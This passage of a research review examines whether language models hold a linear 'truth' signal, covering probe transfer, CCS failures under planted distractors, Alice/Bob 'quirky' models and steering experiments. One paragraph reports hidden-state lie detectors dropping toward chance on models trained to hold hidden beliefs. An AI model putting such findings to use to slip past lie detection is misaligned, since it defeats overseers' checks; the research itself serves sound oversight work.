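Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations, the ordinary cosine sometimes accounted for as little as 1%. Several pairs of truth types had ordinary cosines near zero even though their probes transferred almost perfectly.

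The 98% figure is less remarkable than it sounds. The numerator in the formula is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between their scores on the same test statements. If one probe was trained on the test dataset and is nearly perfect there, a probe trained on another dataset that agrees with it will also have a high AUROC. The measure is therefore close to a restatement of transfer and doesn't explain why some probes transfer. It does show that two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can classify statements almost identically.

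More recent results show the danger of relying on ordinary cosines. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied five post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice answers, so they were testing statement truth, although the paper calls it correctness. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. They did this for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), high-school biology from MMLU, and TruthfulQA.

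Most pairs of directions had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value, and none exceeded 0.31. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models have independent subspaces for different kinds of correctness, and that this explains which directions transfer. Their transfer results don't fit that explanation very well. The table shows how many percentage points the ARC direction gained or lost compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

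| Test questions | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

In Qwen 1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction gained 20.4 points on biology. In Gemma 2B, the cosine was 0.25 and the gain was about the same. The biology direction gained nothing in Qwen and 7.7 points in Gemma, probably because MMLU provides so few examples to fit it on. Fitting on few examples makes a direction noisy, and noise alone lowers the cosine between two directions. If two noisy estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.4 with it, and their errors are unrelated, their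 cosine with each other will be about 0.16.

The losses on HellaSwag are hard to interpret as well. In Gemma and Llama, even a direction fitted on HellaSwag did worse than the model's own probabilities, so the method fails on that task even without transfer. TruthfulQA gives the strongest evidence for a separate direction, since its own direction did far better than the one fitted on another task. But its answers have surface patterns, and a direction fitted on 50 of its questions could reflect those patterns.

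Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the ARC direction could pick out correct answers. A model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the direction was used to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to format, because the generated answers were longer and looser than the ones used to fit the direction. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation. The null result would also be expected if statement truth and answer correctness depended on different signals.

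### Found or assembled

The claim that general directions exist depends heavily on the probe that Ying and colleagues fitted on all their datasets. Such a probe can succeed even if the tasks share no signal. For example, a model's hidden states might consist of two numbers. In task A, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In task B, true statements are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1).

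| Probe | Weights | AUROC on task A | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fitted on B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fitted on both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

This model uses entirely separate signals for the two tasks, and a probe trained on either task alone does not transfer to the other. The joint probe is perfect on both because it adds the two signals. With thousands of dimensions, a joint probe could do this for many tasks.

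Something similar seems to happen with answer correctness. When Azizian and colleagues fitted one probe on all seven datasets, it performed about as well as the sum of seven probes fitted separately, one per dataset. When they tried to build each task's direction from the other six, the result fell short of the task's own probe. Both findings fit a model with largely separate signals for each task, though the joint probe's success alone would have looked like evidence for a universal direction.

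Ying and colleagues offer a second line of evidence, from erasure. Their procedure fits a probe on all datasets and then removes its direction from every hidden state. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, each hidden state h becomes

h − (h · v) v

Ying and colleagues fitted one probe jointly on all the datasets, removed the direction it found, fitted a new joint probe on what remained, and repeated. This gave a series of perpendicular directions that worked on every dataset. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark of deception about insider trading. They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets in the same way, and then fitted probes on single datasets. These last probes still worked on their own dataset but were close to chance on most others. Ying and colleagues interpret the directions that worked on every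 dataset as general and those from single datasets as specific.

The toy model would pass much the same test. Removing the joint direction (1, 1) moves task A's true statements from (1, 0) to (½, −½) and task B's from (0, 1) to (−½, ½). No single direction now works for both tasks, but a probe fitted on either task still classifies that task perfectly. The procedure therefore reports one "general" direction followed by specific ones, even though the model never had a general signal. It would report several general directions in a row only if each task had several separate signals, which is quite possible in a large model. Ying and colleagues partly allow for this. They suggest that their general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, which could explain why it steers the model poorly.

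In another, more informative experiment, they used LEACE to remove everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then refitted probes for the other kinds. The refitted probes still worked perfectly on their own data, whereas they would have failed if all five kinds depended on a single direction. They transferred to some kinds and not to others, and which transfers failed depended on which kind had been erased. This is good evidence against a single truth direction, and it suggests that there are several, each shared by some kinds of truth but not all.

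The best test of a shared signal is whether a probe works on a task it wasn't trained on, because it can't have learned a signal specific to that task. This evidence is strong for plain statements. Probes trained on number comparisons transfer to Spanish words, those trained on one-step sums transfer to cities, and those trained on definitions transfer to facts and fiction. The evidence is weak for harder statements and for the model's own errors. For sycophantic lies, it is weak in chat models and somewhat stronger in base models.

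This pattern is roughly what the truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts. A shared signal lowers the loss only if the truth of one claim helps to predict another. Definitions, facts and simple figures appear side by side in the same articles, so a model that noticed an error in one could use it to predict the rest. Text offers much less reason to link the result of a three-step sum to the location of a city, and the link wouldn't help a model that is unable to compare the two.

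The explanation remains untested, because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their small models on a single relation. It could be tested directly by training small models on several relations, some on texts where errors cluster across relations and others on texts where errors occur independently. If co-occurrence causes the sharing, a probe fitted on one relation should transfer to the others only in the models trained on clustered errors.

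## Whether the direction marks truth or something that accompanies it

A probe that transfers between definitions, facts and fiction detects something common to all three, but it may not be truth. True sentences also tend to be more probable than false ones, more common in print and more widely believed. Each of these properties could help a model predict text, so training might produce a signal for any of them. A sentence like "Paris is in France" is true and also has the other properties, so a high score on it can't show which property the probe detects. Researchers need to test sentences that are true but lack one of the other properties, or that are false but have it.

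| What the signal might track | Sentences that separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the text is | "Paris is not in France", which is false although "France" is a likely last word |
| How common the claim was in training | Rarely stated truths and often repeated falsehoods |
| What people believe | Popular misconceptions and little-known facts |
| What the current speaker believes | Claims about which the speaker in the text is wrong |
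| Resemblance to the probe's training sentences | The same facts in different wording |

### Why consistency does not single out truth

CCS looks for a feature that assigns opposite values to opposite answers to a question. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to do this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS losses equally well.

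Take an irrelevant property, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the score h and the "No" version the score 1 − h. Both losses are zero:

consistency loss = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h. A probe that sorts questions by their number of letters therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

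A second theorem covers less confident probes. Given any probe and any list of answers, one can build another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. It replaces each score p with 1 − p wherever the original answer differs from the list. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum is 0.1 away from one in both cases. (The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original one slightly favours low scores.)

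The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that CCS will find them. A linear probe can sort questions by their number of letters only if the model's hidden states encode that number in a suitable way. If several features meet the conditions, which one CCS finds depends on how prominent each is.

### Planted features

Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distracting features to see whether CCS would find them. Their prompts asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and they mainly tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to about 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from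 those ending in "Shed".

Both versions of a contrast pair end in the same word, so it is puzzling that CCS can find this feature. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. For example, one component of the hidden state might be +1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise, while another component records whether the label fits the review.

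| Component | Prompt | "Positive" version | "Negative" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and word | ends in "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| Label and word | ends in "Shed" | −1 | +1 |
| Label and review | glowing review | +1 | −1 |
| Label and review | damning review | −1 | +1 |

CCS normalises the "positive" versions by subtracting their average from each of them. That average is zero for both components, so this removes neither. Both components flip within every pair, as CCS requires, and CCS will probably find the one that varies more.

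Laurito and colleagues address this by grouping pairs with similar hidden states, which here separates the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and then normalising each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" version has +1 for label and word, so subtracting their average removes that component. The component for label and review remains because each group contains both glowing and damning reviews. To avoid grouping the pairs by truth, they cluster the average of each pair's two hidden states, in which the truth component cancels.

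They repeated several of the experiments, with these accuracies for Mistral-7B:

| Test | CCS | CCS with clustering | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with a character's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Common claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Common claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

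The second row comes from a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then says she thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice, rather than an opinion.

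Their next experiment avoids this problem because Alice gives no opinion on the text. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result in three other models, where CCS stayed accurate with or without clustering. They generally found weaker distraction effects than the original study had.

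These experiments count against using consistency to find truth, but not against the existence of a truth signal. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained the right answers.

Burns held that a model has only a few truth-like features, which researchers could tell apart. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, and the company experiment, if it holds up, supports their view. Training can't have stored a feature for this particular Alice, so the model must have worked out Alice's answers from the prompt. The number of truth-like features might then depend on the characters in the text as well as on what the model learned in training.

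### How likely the text is

To test whether likelihood could explain their results, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claim. Each ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to LLaMA-13B. A probe fitted on these texts learns to separate likely from unlikely text and cannot use truth to do so.

Likelihood probes did well on statements about Spanish words, where truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B. But the correlation is negative for negated statements (−0.89 for translations and −0.63 for cities), because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. The probes did worse than chance on datasets with such negative correlations.

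A probe that detects only likelihood should therefore misclassify most negated statements. Probes fitted on both affirmative and negated statements classify the negated ones correctly at suitable layers, so those probes can't be detecting likelihood alone.

### What people write and believe

Testing on negated statements is much less useful for separating truth from common belief. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject "Paris is not in France", so a signal for what people believe would pass the same test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their curated statements are simple and uncontroversial.

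A better test would fit a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to claims that most people get wrong. Suppose most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that tracks truth should still score "The capital of Australia is Canberra" above the same sentence with Sydney, so its AUROC over many such pairs would be above 0.5. A probe that tracks popular belief should score the Sydney version higher, which would put its AUROC below 0.5. To test frequency separately, researchers would also need to count how often each claim occurs in the training text, which is possible for models with public training data, such as OLMo.

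TruthfulQA comes close to the first test because its questions cover popular misconceptions. Armstrong and colleagues' direction for school science did better on it than the models' own probabilities. This suggests that the direction reflects popular errors less than the models' output does, although surface patterns in TruthfulQA could account for part of the gain.

Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to test whether the prompt changes what unsupervised probes find. Adding an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths made the probes more accurate in Chinchilla, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". The differences were less systematic in other models. They argue that such an instruction shouldn't matter if the probes detect knowledge. That may be too strong, since an instruction to be literal can change what a question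 means. For example, a question about what happens when someone breaks a mirror could be about the superstition or about what physically happens to the glass.

Laurito and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a collection of common claims, many designed to exploit misconceptions. The professor prompt raised CCS accuracy from 0.66 to 0.76, and clustering made no difference. Logistic regression trained with labels scored 0.81 under every prompt. The professor prompt apparently made the right answer more prominent in the hidden states, but no easier to detect for a classifier trained with labels.

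### What the speaker believes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic attempt to separate truth from the speaker's view. They tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They tuned each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models.

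Bob's errors follow rules. For example, Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich, and so wrongly places Sydney there. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob's, where the two often differ. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe would have an AUROC of 1 if it followed the truth and 0 if it followed the model's output. The probes mostly followed the truth, especially in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed Bob's answers instead.

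To measure how much of the truth the probes recovered, Mallen and colleagues used this formula:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted with Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers fitted probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

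CCS recovered 54% in the harder test. It rarely switched to following Bob, although the planted-feature experiments suggest that CCS easily picks up other features. But it recovered only 15% when the researchers fitted it on all the prompts, including Bob's. The ability to use unlabelled data from the untrusted speaker is supposed to be an advantage of the method, but here using that data lowered its performance.

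These are good reasons to think a truth signal can be separate from what the speaker will say. They are weaker evidence that text prediction produces such a signal, because the tuning rewarded correct answers in Alice's prompts. The tuning may have created part of the signal or made it more prominent. The test also covers only one kind of speaker, a named character with a single fixed rule for each task.

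Models can evidently represent the speaker's view as well. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) used short stories where a character might be mistaken. Linear probes could decode both what the character believed and what was true in the story.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

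### What the surrounding text says

Even when a text has no characters, a probe may respond to what the text claims instead of the facts. Schouten and colleagues tested this by placing premises before a statement and measuring how the probe's score changed. They used two sizes of Llama-2, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

One dataset contains descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. If a description says "Four children are playing in some water", then "The children are wet" becomes more likely to be true, and a good probe should give that statement a higher score. The other dataset pairs school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest day, with premises that help answer them. The researchers also tried unrelated premises and premises made of random characters to check that relevance mattered.

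The table shows results for logistic regression on the science questions in Llama-2-7B. The last two columns give the average size of the change in score, as a multiple of the change that the relevant premise caused.

| Probe fitted on | Score when premises support the statement | Score when premises contradict it | Effect of unrelated premise | Effect of random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
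| Statements without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Statements with premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Without any premise, the average score was 0.50. Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction, even for a probe fitted only on texts without premises. But for that probe, random characters changed the score about as much as relevant premises did. Fitting on statements with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters. These comparisons are ratios to the effect of a relevant premise, so they may exaggerate the problem when that premise barely changes the score. The researchers reduced this distortion by leaving out extreme values.

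Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe both beat chance and ignored the premises. So the probes don't seem to detect a fixed truth value that the model computes before it takes the context into account. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo was also more sensitive in its later layers to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They take this as a sign that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation.

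The byproduct explanation would predict some sensitivity to context. A model that predicts the next sentence of a story needs to track what is true in the story, and in most texts the earlier sentences are good evidence about the later ones. But learning to predict text gives no obvious reason why random characters in the context should change whether a statement is classified as true, so that effect suggests the direction mixes truth with something else.

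### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can fail on new wording because it has learned something specific to the sentences it was fitted on, as the probes that failed on "not" did. It can also fail because the model no longer separates true sentences from false ones when the wording changes. To distinguish these explanations, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted new probes on the altered sentences. If the model still separates true from false, a new probe should detect it.

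They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of the film character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has an average penalty of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. To check this measure, they compared OLMo's perplexity with counts of phrases in its public training text, and the two were closely related.

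In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on the original sentences had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset. The scores fell as the text became less familiar. This happened in all four model families, with linear and non-linear probes, and when the researchers asked the model directly whether a statement was true. It happened even for exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to the training text.

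Not all of the results fit that conclusion. Negation had no effect on the scores of refitted non-linear probes, which suggests that the earlier failures on negated sentences were due to the probes rather than the models. Translation lowered the scores even though the translated text was no less familiar, as measured by perplexity. Topics with more familiar text weren't reliably more robust either. Questions on electrical engineering were more robust than questions on US history, although the history questions had lower perplexity.

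A fall in the scores also doesn't show that the original signal tracked something other than truth. A typo can change a name so much that the model can't recognise it and so can't look up the fact. Machine translation can change what a sentence says. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are often unnatural, and say that unusual paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to generate automatically.

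Mallen and colleagues tested the quirky models with more natural wording, using at least ten templates per dataset instead of one. In Mistral 7B, the share of the truth recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, while the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to about zero. Varied wording made the truth much less prominent but still readable. However, they used the same templates for fitting and testing, so the results don't show how well either method works on new wording.

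### Claims the model cannot judge

Most probes classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Their datasets include statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A signal that tracked how well a claim fits the model's knowledge should differ between these statements and known truths or known falsehoods.

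The same problem affects real facts. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for rejecting it. A probe trained with this sentence labeled "false" is partly learning the researchers' knowledge rather than the model's.

Their alternative fits three probes, each separating one kind of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two. It combines the three scores into probabilities, then returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. The set can have two labels when the evidence is unclear, or none when a statement looks unlike anything in the training data.

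Across 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a signal for statements that are neither true nor false, separate from the signals for true and false. Ordinary two-way probes often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence. They also found that the hidden states do not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not necessarily evidence of falsehood. Common probes did not find a direction that transferred reliably between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

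The "neither" signal may reflect unfamiliar names rather than a judgment that evidence is missing. A probe could detect invented names as unfamiliar strings of letters, without any comparison between the claim and stored facts. Real but obscure places would make a harder test, especially if researchers could check that the training text never mentioned them. Still, the confident scores on invented cities show that a two-way probe can be accurate on known facts while its scores on unknown claims mean very little.

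### An argument from logic

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can capture truth. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. English can describe a truth probe, so one can write the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." This sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way.

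Allowing scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. "This sentence is not true" could consistently score 0.5, because its negation would also score 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" creates a new contradiction, since a score below 0.5 would make it true and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false.

Jansma fitted a probe for Qwen3.5-4B on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary sentences and made mistakes only on arithmetic. Its scores for paradoxical sentences were erratic. Self-reference alone was not the cause, because the probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English".

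The argument proves that no probe can be right about every sentence. A human fact-checker can't correctly classify "The fact-checker will mark this sentence as false" either, but can still tell where Paris is. The statements in probing studies are about cities, sums and Spanish words, not about the probe itself, so Tarski's theorem doesn't rule out a probe that is right about all of them.

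## Whether models use the signal when they predict

A signal that tracks truth lowers the loss only if it changes the probabilities the model gives to later words. If the signal developed in training because it helps with prediction, changing it should change what the model predicts next. A signal that probes can read but that has no effect on later predictions would count against the byproduct explanation. To test this, researchers alter a model's hidden states while it processes a text and see how the output changes.

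### Patching, steering and removal

Patching copies a hidden state from one text into another. A researcher might run a model on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", take the hidden state at the full stop in the first run and insert it at the same place in the second. If the model then treats the second sentence as true, the copied state carries information that affects the answer. But patching copies everything in the hidden state, including any trace of the word "France", so it locates the information without identifying it.

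Steering is more specific because it adds one chosen vector, such as a truth direction. If the output changes as expected, moving the hidden state along that direction is enough to change it. But a large enough push in almost any direction will change something, so steering needs to be compared with random vectors of the same length. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing the direction for one kind of moral concern from OLMo-2 7B harmed the model's continuations about that concern more than its other continuations, but notes that without a random control, the harm could be a generic effect of interfering with any stable direction.

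Removal experiments delete a direction from the hidden state to test whether the model depends on it. A null result is hard to interpret. For example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers that are all +1 after a true statement and all −1 after a false one, and that later layers use only the sum of the first two.

| Intervention after a false statement | First number | Second number | Sum used by later layers |
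|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Remove the first number | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Add 4 to the first number | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Remove or change the third number | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Adding 4 to the first number makes later layers treat the statement as true. Removing that number only weakens the signal, because the second number is a copy of it. The third number has no effect, even though a probe could use it to distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly.

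### False sentences before a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues ran the test closest to the byproduct explanation. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences from CounterFact about which language a person speaks, and measured the probability of the right language after true or false sentences about other people. Over 128 sets of sentences, the loss on the right answer was 1.52 higher after two false sentences than after true ones, which means its probability was about 4.55 times lower. For example, a probability of 0.8 after true sentences would fall to about 0.18 after false ones.

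We would expect this drop from a model that has learned that false statements occur together. But the drop doesn't show that the truth direction is responsible, so the researchers also steered the model. They subtracted the average hidden state of false sentences from that of true ones, multiplied the difference by 3 and added it to every token's hidden state at layer 11, where probes had worked best in preliminary tests. The probability of the right answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

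I find this the most relevant steering result for the byproduct explanation, because the model is continuing a text and isn't asked to judge anything. However, the paper's main text compares the steered model only with the unsteered one, not with a model steered along a random vector. The model also probably already favours the right answer on simple facts like these, so anything that made it more confident would raise that answer's probability. Repeating the test on facts the model gets wrong would help, since added confidence should then raise the wrong answer's probability.

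### Making a model call a false statement true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth directions control a model's explicit verdicts. They first used patching to find a small group of hidden states that affect the verdict. In LLaMA-13B, they found this group at layer 13, on the full stop that ends the statement. They then steered only this group. Each prompt contained two correctly labelled statements about Spanish words, one false and one true, followed by a new statement for the model to label.

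The outcome is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". To make different probes comparable, they scaled each direction so that adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as far as the probe could tell. They then calculated the normalised indirect effect:

effect = (false statements after steering − false statements before) / (true statements before − false statements before)

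Suppose the average difference is −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the false ones to 0.4. Steering has then closed 0.8 of the original gap of 1.0, so the effect is 0.8. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The same formula, with true and false statements swapped, measures the change from true to false.

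| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
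| "Larger than" | Difference of averages | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The models are base versions of LLaMA-2, and the test statements are all about Spanish words. So a direction fitted on statements about the locations of cities, or about which of two numbers is larger, changes whether the model labels a statement about a Spanish word as true or false. This is good evidence that the model can use the signal these topics share.

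The table also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of its effect. The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, yet in the 13B model the two directions fitted on cities had effects of 0.13 and 0.77. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but weakened its effect in that model from 0.71 to 0.26, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising.

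The last row is more worrying. Its direction comes from text that makes no factual claims, and it is a poor classifier of truth in general. Yet it was more effective than the direction fitted on cities at making the 70B model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish statements may explain this, but they leave the question open. Steering on negated statements, where that correlation is reversed, could test this explanation.

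The prompts also make the model's task unusual. They include two solved examples with truth labels, so any truth signal the model has is obviously useful for the task. The results show that base models can use the signal when a prompt calls for it, but ordinary text rarely does. The same limit applies to the results of Adarsh and colleagues. They steered four models along truth directions and switched the models' "True" and "False" labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen, where steering worked reliably on only some of the data. They chose the combination of layer and strength that switched the most labels, so these are best-case rates.

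### Inference-time intervention and later tests

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, made truth steering well known. It finds the attention heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers and shifts those outputs along their truth directions while the model generates text. The large gain on TruthfulQA suggested that models encoded more knowledge than their answers showed, and that a small intervention could make them express it.

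That interpretation now looks too simple. Li and colleagues both fitted and tested the directions on TruthfulQA, where the true answers have a recognisable style. Shifting a model towards this style would raise its score even if the shift didn't make the model more truthful. Marks and Tegmark therefore steered on statements unlike those used to fit the direction.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) added the missing controls. It fitted a direction on 200 questions and tested it on another 617, a total that matches the size of TruthfulQA. Qwen2-7B's measured score was 9.1 percentage points higher with the strongest push towards correctness than with the strongest push away from it. The same comparison gave a difference of −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one, both within the range of chance. In all six instruction-tuned models tested, the fitted direction beat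 the controls by at least 4 points.

So the effect is specific to the direction, but it is small given the size of the pushes. The strongest pushes were a quarter of the average length of a hidden state, and the 9.1 points are the full difference between two opposite pushes. The comparison with random vectors also doesn't rule out style as the explanation, since a direction for the style of true answers would have a larger effect than random vectors too.

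### General directions that steer badly

Ying and colleagues tested general and specific truth directions on Llama 8B, using 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA, and found that the general directions had less effect than the specific ones. If training produced one general truth signal because it helps with prediction, we might expect the most general direction to have the most effect.

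For each question, they compared the right answer with a wrong answer of the same type taken from another question, such as one person's name with another's. They measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, before and after steering the model at layer 15. Steering with the directions fitted on particular kinds of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the right answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

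These are very small changes. The specific directions also made the competing answer less likely without changing the probability of the right one. That competing answer belongs to a different question, so the model would rarely have given it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering adjusted the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

The effects of steering depended on how confident the model already was in the right answer. Steering did almost nothing when the model favoured the wrong answer. When the model was most confident in the right one, the specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Ying and colleagues conclude that the specific directions reinforce knowledge the model already has.

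They think the general direction failed because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only factual knowledge. This is consistent with the direction fitted on sycophantic answers doing even more harm than the general one. They also suggest that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones. If so, the result is stronger evidence against this particular direction than against the use of truth. A direction shared only by plain factual statements, without the sycophantic answers, would be a fairer candidate for the signal that text prediction is supposed to produce.

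### A scholar living in 1500

The strongest evidence against models using the signal comes from role-playing. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models normally accepted 3% to 6% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, but in the role they accepted 41% to 89%. Truth probe readings on these falsehoods also shifted towards "true".

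The role seems to change the answer mostly through something other than the truth signal. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the hidden states, the effect of the role shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the role had raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, for instance, removing the directions would have lowered it to no less than about 57%.

Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model generates its answer, in case the other probes were in the wrong place. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. Ghosh infers that the role affects the answer mainly through a route that the probes don't detect. He is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the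 mechanism, and the results cover only linear probes.

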